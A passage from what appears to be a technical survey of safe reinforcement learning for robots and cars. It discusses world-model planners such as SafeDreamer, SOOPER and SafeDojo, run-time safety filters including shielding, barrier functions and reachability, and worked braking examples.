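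$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}\qquad (L\neq 1)$$

If existing errors stay the same size ($L=1$), an error of 1 centimetre per step adds up to at most 15 centimetres after 15 steps and 50 centimetres after 50. If each step can enlarge existing errors by 10%, the limits are 32 centimetres and 11.6 metres.

Short rollouts keep the error small but can miss dangers further ahead. At ten steps a second, 15 steps cover 1.5 seconds. A car doing 20 m/s, 35 metres from an obstacle, travels 30 metres in that time, so a 15-step plan to continue at that speed contains no collision. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it is already outside the safe set. Many methods therefore train a critic, a second network that estimates the cost beyond the end of the rollout, though its estimates can also be wrong.

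### Why an optimiser finds the errors

A model can be accurate on average and still be dangerous to use for planning. Suppose it predicts that a car brakes at 5.5 m/s² when the true figure is 5. A planner rewarded for progress keeps the car at full speed for as long as the model allows. At 20 m/s, the car starts braking 36.4 metres before an obstacle but needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. If the model had predicted 4.5 m/s² instead, the car would have started braking at 44.4 metres and lost only a little time.

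Searching through more plans makes this worse. Suppose 500 candidate plans all cut dangerously close to a post, and the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rating each one safe. The chance that at least one is rated safe is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. If cutting close saves time, that plan also has the highest predicted reward, and the planner executes it.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this explanation. They learned the dynamics of two simulated pendulum tasks with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible predictions as well as a mean. A planner that checked the constraint only against the mean prediction violated it in both tasks, while one that checked it against 30 plausible versions of the dynamics stayed safe. The test does not show how many of the violations came from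 the search favouring errors, since the mean prediction would sometimes be wrong for any plan.

### SafeDreamer: discarding plans over the budget

An influential earlier method relied on the model's mean prediction and still worked well in simulation. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extended DreamerV3, a world-model algorithm without constraints. An encoder compresses the robot's camera images into a short code. A second network predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and other networks estimate the image, reward and cost for each code. The cost network is trained on recorded costs.

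At each decision, the planner works as follows:

1. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution and rolls each one out in the world model.
2. It adds up the predicted cost of each sequence, scales this up to the length of a whole episode, and checks whether the result is below the budget.
3. If enough sequences pass, it ranks them by predicted reward. If too few pass, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first, and ignores the reward.
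4. It fits a new normal distribution to the best sequences and repeats the process, for six rounds in total. The robot executes the first action of a sequence from the final distribution.

The rule used when too few sequences are safe resembles CPO's recovery step, which also ignores the reward until the policy satisfies the constraint again. The rule does not guarantee safety, because even the plan with the lowest predicted cost may violate the constraint.

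Huang and colleagues set the budget to 2 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so the predicted costs in a 15-step plan may total at most 0.03. A single certain contact with a cost of 1 would scale up to 67 over the full episode, so the planner in effect rejects any plan with a likely contact. They kept the budget above zero because the learned cost estimates are slightly positive even in safe states. With a budget of zero, the planner might reject every plan and then only ever minimise cost.

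A Lagrangian variant accounts for dangers beyond the 15 steps. It ranks the passing sequences by predicted reward minus a multiplier times the long-term cost, which a critic estimates. The PID rule adjusts the multiplier after each episode outside the model, based on that episode's cost. Another variant skips the search and trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, also using a multiplier.

### SafeDreamer's results

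Huang and colleagues tested these variants on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input. After 2 million simulator steps, the variant without a search earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a multiplier, and its cost was 94.3% lower. Reward has to be compared alongside cost because a robot that never moves has zero cost.

The loss of reward from enforcing safety depended on the task. In a racing game with a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids, the average cost was 0.04, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and the reward was less than 2% lower. In a Formula One task with barriers and fences, the cost fell from 56 to 0.43, but the reward fell by about a fifth.

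Searching with the model at each decision earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, but the policy trained in the model did better in a task where the robot had to push a box. The policy learned to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the box and push faster, a technique the search had difficulty finding.

Huang and colleagues removed model error by giving a similar planner the true simulator instead of a learned model. With 15-step plans and no critic, the planner still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles, so even perfect predictions are not enough if they do not extend far enough ahead.

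*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* criticises this type of planner for treating its cost estimates as exact. Its method trains a safe policy alongside the planner and uses the predicted cost of that policy's plans as the cost limit, which avoids a fixed limit that suits the model only at some stages of training. The robot executes the planner's action only if the critics' reward estimate for it is at least as high as for the policy's action and their cost estimate is no higher. Both the limit and the choice of action still depend on learned estimates.

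### SOOPER: adding uncertainty to the cost

SafeDreamer starts its training with random actions, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method for learning on the real machine that is designed to stay within budget in every training episode. It needs a prior policy, a cautious policy that already meets the budget but earns little reward. Engineers can train this policy in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data.

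SOOPER's world model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn to predict the same thing. Where there is plenty of data they mostly agree, and elsewhere their predictions tend to spread out. The method treats this spread, $\sigma$, as a measure of the model's uncertainty and adds it to the predicted cost:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

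This is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the prior policy $\hat\pi$ afterwards. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the model's uncertainty is penalized. A small penalty can have a large effect because it applies at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.05 per step adds $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$ to the predicted cost.

Before each action, SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost so far in the episode. The learned policy's action goes ahead only if

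$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise, the prior policy acts instead.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost after 20 steps is 3, and the model predicts that the prior policy would incur a further cost of 4. Without the uncertainty term, the total is $3+0.82\times 4=6.3$, and the learned policy may continue. A penalty of 0.05 per step raises the predicted further cost from 4 to 9 and the total to $3+0.82\times 9=10.4$, so the prior takes over. If more data later reduces the penalty to 0.02 per step, the total falls to 7.9 and the learned policy may act in the same situation.

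The rule allows any action after which the prior policy could still finish within budget. The learned policy can therefore visit states that the prior policy would never choose.

### Imagined episodes that end early

The learned policy trains on imagined rollouts, each of which ends where the prior policy would take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior would earn from there. If that estimate is 40, a risky shortcut that triggers the takeover is worth 40 from that point, however much reward lies beyond it. The policy therefore learns to take a safe route worth 60 instead.

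This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with no multiplier to adjust. Ending episodes early also teaches the policy where its actions would be overruled. When Wendl and colleagues removed early termination, costs stayed high in two test tasks. With it, the prior policy took over less often as training went on.

If pessimism keeps the robot away from every state where the model is uncertain, the robot never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. SOOPER therefore rewards the policy for visiting uncertain states during rollouts in the learned model, and relies on the switching rule to limit how far the real robot follows that policy.

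### What the SOOPER theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof requires that:

- random disturbances are independent, Gaussian and of constant size
- the dynamics, reward and cost vary smoothly, with known bounds on how fast they can change and on how complicated the dynamics can be
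- the prior policy meets the budget under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start
- the model is calibrated, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true dynamics lie within its stated margin of error for every state and action, throughout training.

A second theorem states that, under the same assumptions, the average shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as training continues.

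Like the constrained MDP itself, the safety theorem limits the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget. The weight on uncertainty must also be large:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost per step, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the model's margin of error, and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random disturbances. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=4$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$, the weight is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.01 would add about 30 to the cost of every step, when the real cost is at most 1, so the prior policy would hardly ever hand over control. Wendl and colleagues chose the weight themselves in their experiments, and found that raising it made violations less likely but reduced the reward.

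Calibration is the hardest assumption to check. The networks in an ensemble are trained on the same data, so they can all make the same error. If every recorded drive was on dry tarmac, all the networks may predict dry-road grip on ice. The spread of their predictions would then be small, and the uncertainty term would add almost nothing.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a model car

The simulated tests used five tasks in which the prior policy had trained under the wrong dynamics. In the race car task, for example, it had trained on a form of the bicycle model that ignores tyre forces, and SOOPER then had to learn in a simulation that includes them. SOOPER met the budget throughout training in all five tasks, and its reward was similar to or higher than that of any other method that also met the budget. It also stayed safe when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed commands that range from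 −1 to 1, even though these errors violate the theorem's assumption about disturbances.

Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car, which chose an action 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. They started from a prior policy trained in a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre rises with the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre at low speed and still stay within budget. In a second experiment, they trained the prior policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead and got similar results.

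A simple emergency manoeuvre can replace the prior policy. In a navigation task, a hand-written braking rule also kept the robot safe, but learning was slower than with a prior policy that could already reach a larger goal.

### Checking the constraint in several models

SOOPER's penalty can be too cautious because it counts all uncertainty, including uncertainty that has nothing to do with safety. If the networks disagree about how far a car slides across an empty car park, the predicted cost rises even though there is nothing to hit. Vignola and colleagues address this by simulating the policy separately in several plausible models $f^1,\dots,f^M$ and requiring

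$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M$$

where $J_c(\pi,f^m)$ is the policy's expected cost in model $m$ and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. In the car park, every model predicts a cost of zero, and the policy passes.

Suppose the budget is 12, the margin is zero and five models predict costs of 8, 9, 9, 10 and 16. The average is 10.4, so a check on the average would accept the policy. The joint check rejects it because the fifth model's predicted cost exceeds the budget.

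The method also handles exploration by requiring each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than by using a bonus. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the requirement has no effect. In the pendulum task, the method with this requirement found a good policy sooner than two versions of an earlier method that began with several episodes of pure exploration.

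The safety theorem is similar to SOOPER's and also needs a starting policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics. It relies on drawing enough models from a Gaussian process that at least one is probably very close to the truth. The number required is

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

where $B$ limits how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For $n=4$, $B=2$, $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in the pendulum tasks and observed no violations with their main version.

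For more complex robots, an ensemble of five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and the theorem does not apply to this version. In simulated tasks with 25 runs each, it stayed within budget in every training episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. Both methods started from the same offline training.

They also tested it on the same kind of model race car. The world model first learned from 25,000 recorded transitions, and the car then trained for 75 episodes. In three repetitions, it improved on its starting policy and stayed within a budget that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that averaged the five cost estimates had higher costs during training.

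### SafeDojo: imagined video for robot arms

*SafeDojo* applies Lagrangian training in imagination to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. It does not use a prior policy or an uncertainty penalty. Its world model is an adapted video generator that predicts the next eight frames from the current images and eight proposed actions. One network classifies from the frames whether the task has succeeded, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities, with a budget of 0.2.

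Training uses GRPO with separate advantages for reward and cost. The update follows the reward advantage minus a Lagrange multiplier times the cost advantage.

The simulated tests used an arm among obstacles. At level I the obstacles stood near the target object, as in training, and at level II they stood further away, in the arm's path. The last column comes from real arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching an obstacle.

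| Method | Level I: task completed | Level I: no contact | Level I: safe success | Level II: no contact | Level II: safe success | Real arms: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of safe demonstrations | 52% | 64% | 39% | 71% | 43% | 10% |
| AEGIS (run-time filter) | 32% | 82% | 29% | 89% | 31% | 16% |
| SafeVLA (cost budget, no world model) | 54% | 71% | 45% | 76% | 50% | 36% |
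| WMPO (world model, no constraint) | 61% | 64% | 45% | 68% | 46% | 18% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 73% | 53% | 74% | 50% | 70% |

At level I, SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success, mostly because it completed more tasks. It avoided contact only slightly more often than SafeVLA. At level II, SafeVLA touched obstacles less often, and the two methods had practically the same rate of safe success. SafeDojo's advantage was much clearer on the real arms, where it succeeded safely in 35 of 50 trials and SafeVLA in 18.

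On one task, the final policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of episodes. The first figure is an average of estimated probabilities and the second is the share of episodes with contact, so meeting the budget in the learned model is a poor guide to how often the real arm will hit something.

Longer predictions did not help much either. On the same task, with a different initial multiplier, the contact network reached 48% safe success using the present state and the proposed actions. Adding predicted future states raised safe success to 50% but lowered task completion from 60% to 58%. Using future states alone gave 36% safe success. *SafeDojo* attributes the limited benefit to prediction errors that accumulate from one group of eight actions to the next.

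### Where the examples of danger come from

Methods that train on imagined rollouts sometimes still need a simulator. A model can learn what a collision looks like only from data that contains collisions or from another source of knowledge about them. For each group of four tasks, SafeDojo needed 1,500 runs from a conventional simulator, half of them with collisions. It also used 50 safe demonstrations per task from the real arms. SafeDreamer took 2 million simulator steps, about as many as the model-free algorithms in the comparison by Liu, Zhang and Cong, although SafeDreamer had to learn from camera images.

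*VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes labelling driving recordings with a vision-language model, which uses each camera image and the car's speed to give the scene a safety score between 0 and 1. A stopped school bus with children crossing should get a low score even if nobody in the recording comes to harm. The world model learns to predict these scores in imagined drives, and a low predicted score weakens the updates that pursue reward. The method also keeps a separate cost and multiplier.

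This lets a policy train without further driving, and it can add warnings that a collision cost would miss. But the scores are only the vision-language model's judgement, so its errors become errors in the training target. Qu and colleagues also warn that imagination alone does not guarantee safety, especially early in training, when the world model is still inaccurate.

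## Filtering actions at run time

Training makes unsafe actions rarer but seldom rules them out. A safety filter is a separate program that checks every action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the machine. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides each filter into a monitor, which evaluates the proposed action, and an intervention, which supplies a different one. The filter uses the machine's state and the proposed action, so engineers can add it to any policy without retraining it. Designs differ mainly in how they determine whether an action would take the machine out of the safe set.

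### Simulating a fallback policy

The most direct check is to simulate what would happen if a fallback policy took over right after the proposed action. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe a common version called model predictive shielding. At each decision, the filter works as follows:

1. It simulates the learned policy for one time step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for a fixed time.
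3. If the whole run avoids failure and ends in a state that the fallback policy can keep safe for ever, such as a standstill, the learned policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 42.5 metres from a stationary obstacle, and can brake at 5 m/s². The policy proposes to hold this speed. After a tenth of a second, the car would have 40.5 metres left and need 40 to stop, so the filter accepts the proposal. At the next decision, the same proposal would leave only 38.5 metres, so the fallback policy brakes instead, and the car stops half a metre from the obstacle.

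Whenever the filter rejects an action, the fallback run it approved one step earlier is still available. A drive that starts safe therefore stays safe, as long as the predictions are right. In the example, a position estimate 0.2 seconds old would be wrong by 4 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle. *Physical AI* lists fresh state estimates, control deadlines and rules for handing control back among the practical requirements.

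The filter needs a model that simulates the machine and everything it might hit, with a known limit on the model's error. The model can be any program that simulates forward in time. Each decision takes one rollout from the current state, so the method scales well to machines with many state variables. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the filter took 2.6 milliseconds per decision for a car model with eight state variables and realistic tyre forces.

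A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed fallback policy with a search. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) explains that the filter looks for a sequence of actions that ends in a safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. It can find safe sequences that a fixed policy would miss, and it can adjust an action slightly instead of discarding it. However, it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and must allow for every state the machine could reach given the model's error.

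### Solving for the nearest action that meets a barrier condition

Engineers can also build a filter on a barrier function $h$, a safety margin that must not shrink too fast. At each step, this filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(s)$$

Here $u_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied this kind of condition to adaptive cruise control. The controller treated the safe distance as a hard constraint and departed from the driver's chosen speed when the two conflicted.

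For the braking car, the margin is $h=x-v^2/10$, and the condition limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a\ \le\ 5\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\Big)$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may not accelerate once it is 60 metres from the obstacle. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres at its maximum of 5 m/s². The filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently than model predictive shielding, which allows full speed until the last moment.

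This design needs equations of motion in which the controls appear linearly. The problem is then a quadratic program with one unknown per control, which a computer solves quickly. Finding a valid barrier function beforehand is difficult. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that exact formulas typically exist only for special cases.

The program may have no solution if the barrier function is invalid. If an engineer assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² but the wet road allows only 5, the filter will at some point require braking that the car cannot deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that detect such conflicts in advance, but only for linear systems. An engineer can also compute the margin by simulating a fallback policy, which took 27.9 milliseconds per decision on the same eight-variable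 car.

A safety filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the robot heads straight for a goal behind a round post, the filter removes the part of its motion that points at the post, which leaves no motion at all. In the best case, the slightest sideways push frees the robot. But according to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), some combinations of controller and barrier function create resting points that attract the robot from nearby states.

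### Looking up a safety value

Reachability analysis computes the safe set itself. Let $g(s)$ be the present margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, with negative values for failure. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will occur from state $s$ onwards if every action is the best one for safety. When the next state $f(s,a)$ is certain, it satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

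For the braking car, $V$ is the same margin as before, and the safe set consists of the states with $V\ge 0$. Building and using the filter takes three steps:

1. Before the machine runs, compute $V$ at every point of a grid of states, applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.
2. During the run, look up the value of the state that the proposed action leads to.
3. Accept the action if this value is at least zero. Otherwise, take the action that leads to the highest value.

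The calculation needs the dynamics over the whole grid, including the worst disturbances to allow for. The look-up is fast, but each added state variable multiplies the number of grid cells. At the resolution used in the earlier example of a simple car, a grid with six variables would have 64 trillion cells. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) calls the method practically intractable beyond about five dimensions.

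For larger systems, a neural network can approximate the value. Some methods train the network using the equations of motion, while others train it by trial and error in a simulator, which requires no equations. Either way, an error in the network can make the filter accept an unsafe action.

### The separation theorem

A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces every other proposed action with one that keeps the machine in the safe set. Oh and colleagues proved that such a filter does not lower the best achievable reward, although many researchers have assumed that filters hinder learning and limit the reward a policy can earn.

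Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- every training run starts in the safe set
- the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded
- a perfect filter exists and does not change over time.

Under these assumptions, every run stays safe throughout training, whatever actions the policy outputs. Algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with the filter in place, given the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration. If a policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the reward of the policy and filter together is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best safe policy.

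For example, suppose that in some state, braking leads to a total future reward of 3, coasting to 5 and accelerating to 9, but accelerating is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with braking. Proposing to brake, coast or accelerate then earns 3, 5 or 3, respectively. The best proposal is coasting, which is also the best safe action.

The general proof uses the same idea. The filter's outputs are exactly the safe actions, because it never outputs an unsafe one and the policy can obtain any safe one by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action:

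$$\sup_{a\in A}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

In this equation, $V$ stands for future reward, not the safety value. The left side defines the best reward in the filtered environment, and the right side defines the best reward among safe policies. The discount factor ensures that each definition has only one solution, so the two rewards are equal in every state.

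The filter has to stay in place after training. In the example, a policy that proposes accelerating is safe only with the filter. The theorem also covers only the reward that training can eventually reach, not how long that takes.

### Tests in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the first, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the second, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

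The car's observations contained 72 and 40 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and an approximate safety value. They built two filters from these. One looked up the learned value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and accepted the action if the car came almost to rest.

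The researchers trained the driving policy with SAC under each filter, using five random seeds. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a filter, ending each run at the first violation, and CPO with a cost budget.

With the rollout filter, the driving policy committed no violations in either task during training. With the learned value, it committed some, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or CPO. CPO had the most violations in the goal task, and unfiltered SAC had the most in the circle task.

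In the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. In the circle task, the policy with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the most. Oh and colleagues suggest that high speed near the wall leads to many crashes, and that the filter keeps the policy from wasting training steps on them.

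These results agree with the theorem, but they do not show that the policies reached the best safe reward, because that reward is unknown for these tasks. The conditions were also favourable, since the obstacles stood still and a stopped car was always safe, whereas stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. The violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million simulator steps, compared with 100,000 and 150,000 for the driving policies.

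### What an over-cautious filter costs

If the filter in the small example also replaced coasting with braking, the best achievable reward would fall from 5 to 3. Kim and colleagues show how this happens with filters that rely on a fallback policy. In their simulation, a robot had to drive through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback policy was to return to a recess in the wall.

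Past a certain point, the robot could no longer get back to the recess in time, but it could still reach the goal safely. Model predictive shielding assumes that the fallback policy takes over after one step, so it kept sending the robot back. A method called gatekeeper let the robot through because it tries many times for switching to the fallback policy and accepts the controller's action if any of them gives a safe run.

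In a second test, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane. The fallback policy was to change to an empty lane further over. Each row of the table averages five runs.

| Filter | Hallway: controller left in charge | Hallway: goal reached | Motorway: controller left in charge | Motorway: time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function from fallback runs | 29% | No | 61% | 27.9 ms |
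| Model predictive shielding | 55% | No | 68% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 88% | Yes | 100% | 3.6 ms |

On the motorway, the first two filters made the car change lanes for no reason. The advantage of gatekeeper depends on predicting other vehicles correctly over a longer period, which in the hallway can be up to ten seconds before the fallback begins. With a short search, gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding.

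### A learned filter on a humanoid robot

For complex robots, a perfect filter is out of reach. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained an approximate one for a humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering protected areas. One network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the worst harm that will follow an action even if all later actions are as safe as possible. A value above zero means a violation. The filter is a second network, which training adjusts to minimise

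$$\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)+\delta\big)$$

where $a$ is the filter's output and $\delta$ a safety margin. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training until safety dominates. The filter needs no equations of motion, and at run time it computes its output in a single pass, without a search.

The table shows results from 4,096 simulated walks. The barrier filter used a much simpler model of the robot's motion and corrected the commands given to an already trained walking policy.

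| Filter | Walks without a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Barrier filter, moderate setting | 99.7% | 2,362 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The cautious barrier filter was as safe as the learned one but earned 11% less reward. Part of this gap may arise because only the learned filter's walking policy was trained with its filter. The moderate barrier filter came close to the learned one on both safety and reward, with 12 violations to the learned filter's 2.

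The loss also determines what the filter does when no action is safe, a case in which a strict projection has no solution. The second term is then positive for every action, and a large $\lambda$ makes the filter favour the action with the least predicted harm. When a strong shove made a violation likely, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. It avoided violations in 85.5% of these runs, about the same as the best barrier filter (84.5%), but its return was about 30% lower.

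Zhang and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee, because its networks only approximate the safety value. They also demonstrated it on a real robot but did not measure how often it failed.

### Chattering

A filter can also make a machine shake by intervening repeatedly, which is called chattering. For example, if a policy steers towards a point beyond the edge of the lane, the filter turns the car back. The policy's next action is then safe, so the filter allows it, and the car returns to the edge, where the filter intervenes again. Chattering wastes control effort and can undermine the safety guarantee, because engineers often fit the filter's model to smoother movements.

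In their 2023 paper, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trace chattering in predictive filters to the objective, which minimises only the next correction. They instead minimise the total correction over the next $M$ steps:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}w_j\,\big\|\pi(x_j)-u_j\big\|^2$$

where $\pi(x_j)$ is the action that the policy would propose $j$ steps ahead, $u_j$ is the filter's planned action and $w_j$ is a weight. The filter finds the future proposals by simulating the policy, so this version does not work for a human driver.

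In a test on a small real drone, the target path went 1.5 metres to each side, twice as far as the constraint allowed. With the ordinary filter, the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimetres on average near the limit. A filter that looked ten steps ahead reduced this to 3.6 centimetres. It intervened more often, in 194 of 497 steps instead of 76, but its largest correction was a third smaller. In simulation, the longer horizon increased computing time by 60%.

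Barrier filters reduce the problem differently. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier condition takes effect gradually, while a rule that applies only at the boundary makes the control jump there. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues count barrier filters among those that can chatter.

### Adding the filter after training or before

A policy trained with the filter can learn to avoid actions that the filter would correct. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared training with and without the filter on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight slightly too large for its permitted space. In the filtered training, every run started from a state that the filter could keep safe, and larger corrections reduced the reward more. The highest possible return was 250.

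| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| With filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| With filter, larger penalty for corrections | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

Adding a filter to the finished policy in the first row reduced its return by 10%. Training with the filter recovered most of this loss, but training with a simple penalty for violations did nearly as well. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Results on a real drone were similar, with a return of 316 out of 375 after training with the filter, 312 after training with a penalty and 264 after training with neither.

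Zhang and colleagues found a much larger difference on the circle task. Without training under the filter, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, although the three training runs varied widely. A new policy trained under an already finished filter scored 18.5. One filter can therefore serve several policies, as the separation theorem suggests.

The clearest benefit of training with a filter is fewer constraint violations while the model learns, which matters most when it learns on a real machine. A few violations remained in the drone simulation because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter always found a solution. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter.

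A filter used during training can replace different unsafe actions with the same safe one. If it requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, proposals to brake at 0 and 2 m/s² both become 2.5 and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward which was closer to being safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing and found it more harmful when training passes gradients through the filter than when it treats the filter as part of the environment.

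Penalising each correction restores the missing information. With a perfect filter, the penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the safe action directly.

A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. In the drone test, the policy with the small penalty had a return of 214 with the filter and 31 without it. The policy with the larger penalty lost no return when the filter was removed, but it still broke the constraints.

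## What each method does when the constraint conflicts with the learned objective

Methods can behave very differently when the learned objective is unsafe, even if they behave alike when it is safe. In the stopping example, the car can safely drive at up to 20 m/s, but the recorded drivers drove at 22 m/s. The imitation loss for a speed $v$ is $\tfrac12(v-22)^2$, so driving at the limit gives a loss of 2 and matching the drivers' speed gives a loss of zero.

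### The stopping example under each method

With plain cloning, the car drives at 22 m/s. If engineers first change the recorded speeds to the limit of 20 m/s, the car drives at roughly 20 m/s, sometimes above and sometimes below, so it still exceeds the limit about half the time.

With a quadratic penalty, the car slightly exceeds the speed limit, travelling at 21 m/s when the penalty weight is 1 and 20.02 m/s when it is 100.

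A Lagrange multiplier settles at 2, which gives exactly 20 m/s. Had the drivers done 25 m/s, it would have had to reach 5.

Finding that value takes many small updates because, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero if the policy's mean cost is under budget and as large as allowed if it is over. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this response "bang-bang". A quadratic term that discourages large multipliers smooths the response, but it lets the policy settle slightly over the limit, as a penalty does. If the multiplier is ten times the excess speed, the car settles at 20.18 m/s, just as it does with a penalty of weight 10.

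Projection and a run-time filter both reduce a proposed speed of 22 m/s to the limit of 20 m/s. The network behind the filter still proposes 22 m/s because its training data contain no other speed, so the car would drive at 22 m/s if someone later removed the filter. Training the network through the correction doesn't necessarily change this, because different proposed actions can lead to the same executed action, a problem called action aliasing. The method in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the training signal by the effect of the proposed action on the executed one. That effect is zero here, since a proposal slightly above or below 22 m/s would still be corrected to 20 m/s.

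If a cost budget allows one trip in ten to break the limit, the best policy drives at 22 m/s on those trips and at 20 m/s on the rest, for an average loss of 1.8. Slowing to 20.1 m/s on the fast trips would only increase the loss, because any excess counts the same against the budget.

A planner with a learned dynamics model rejects any speed at which it predicts the car cannot stop in time. If the model overestimates braking deceleration by 10%, as in the earlier example, the planner accepts speeds up to 21 m/s.

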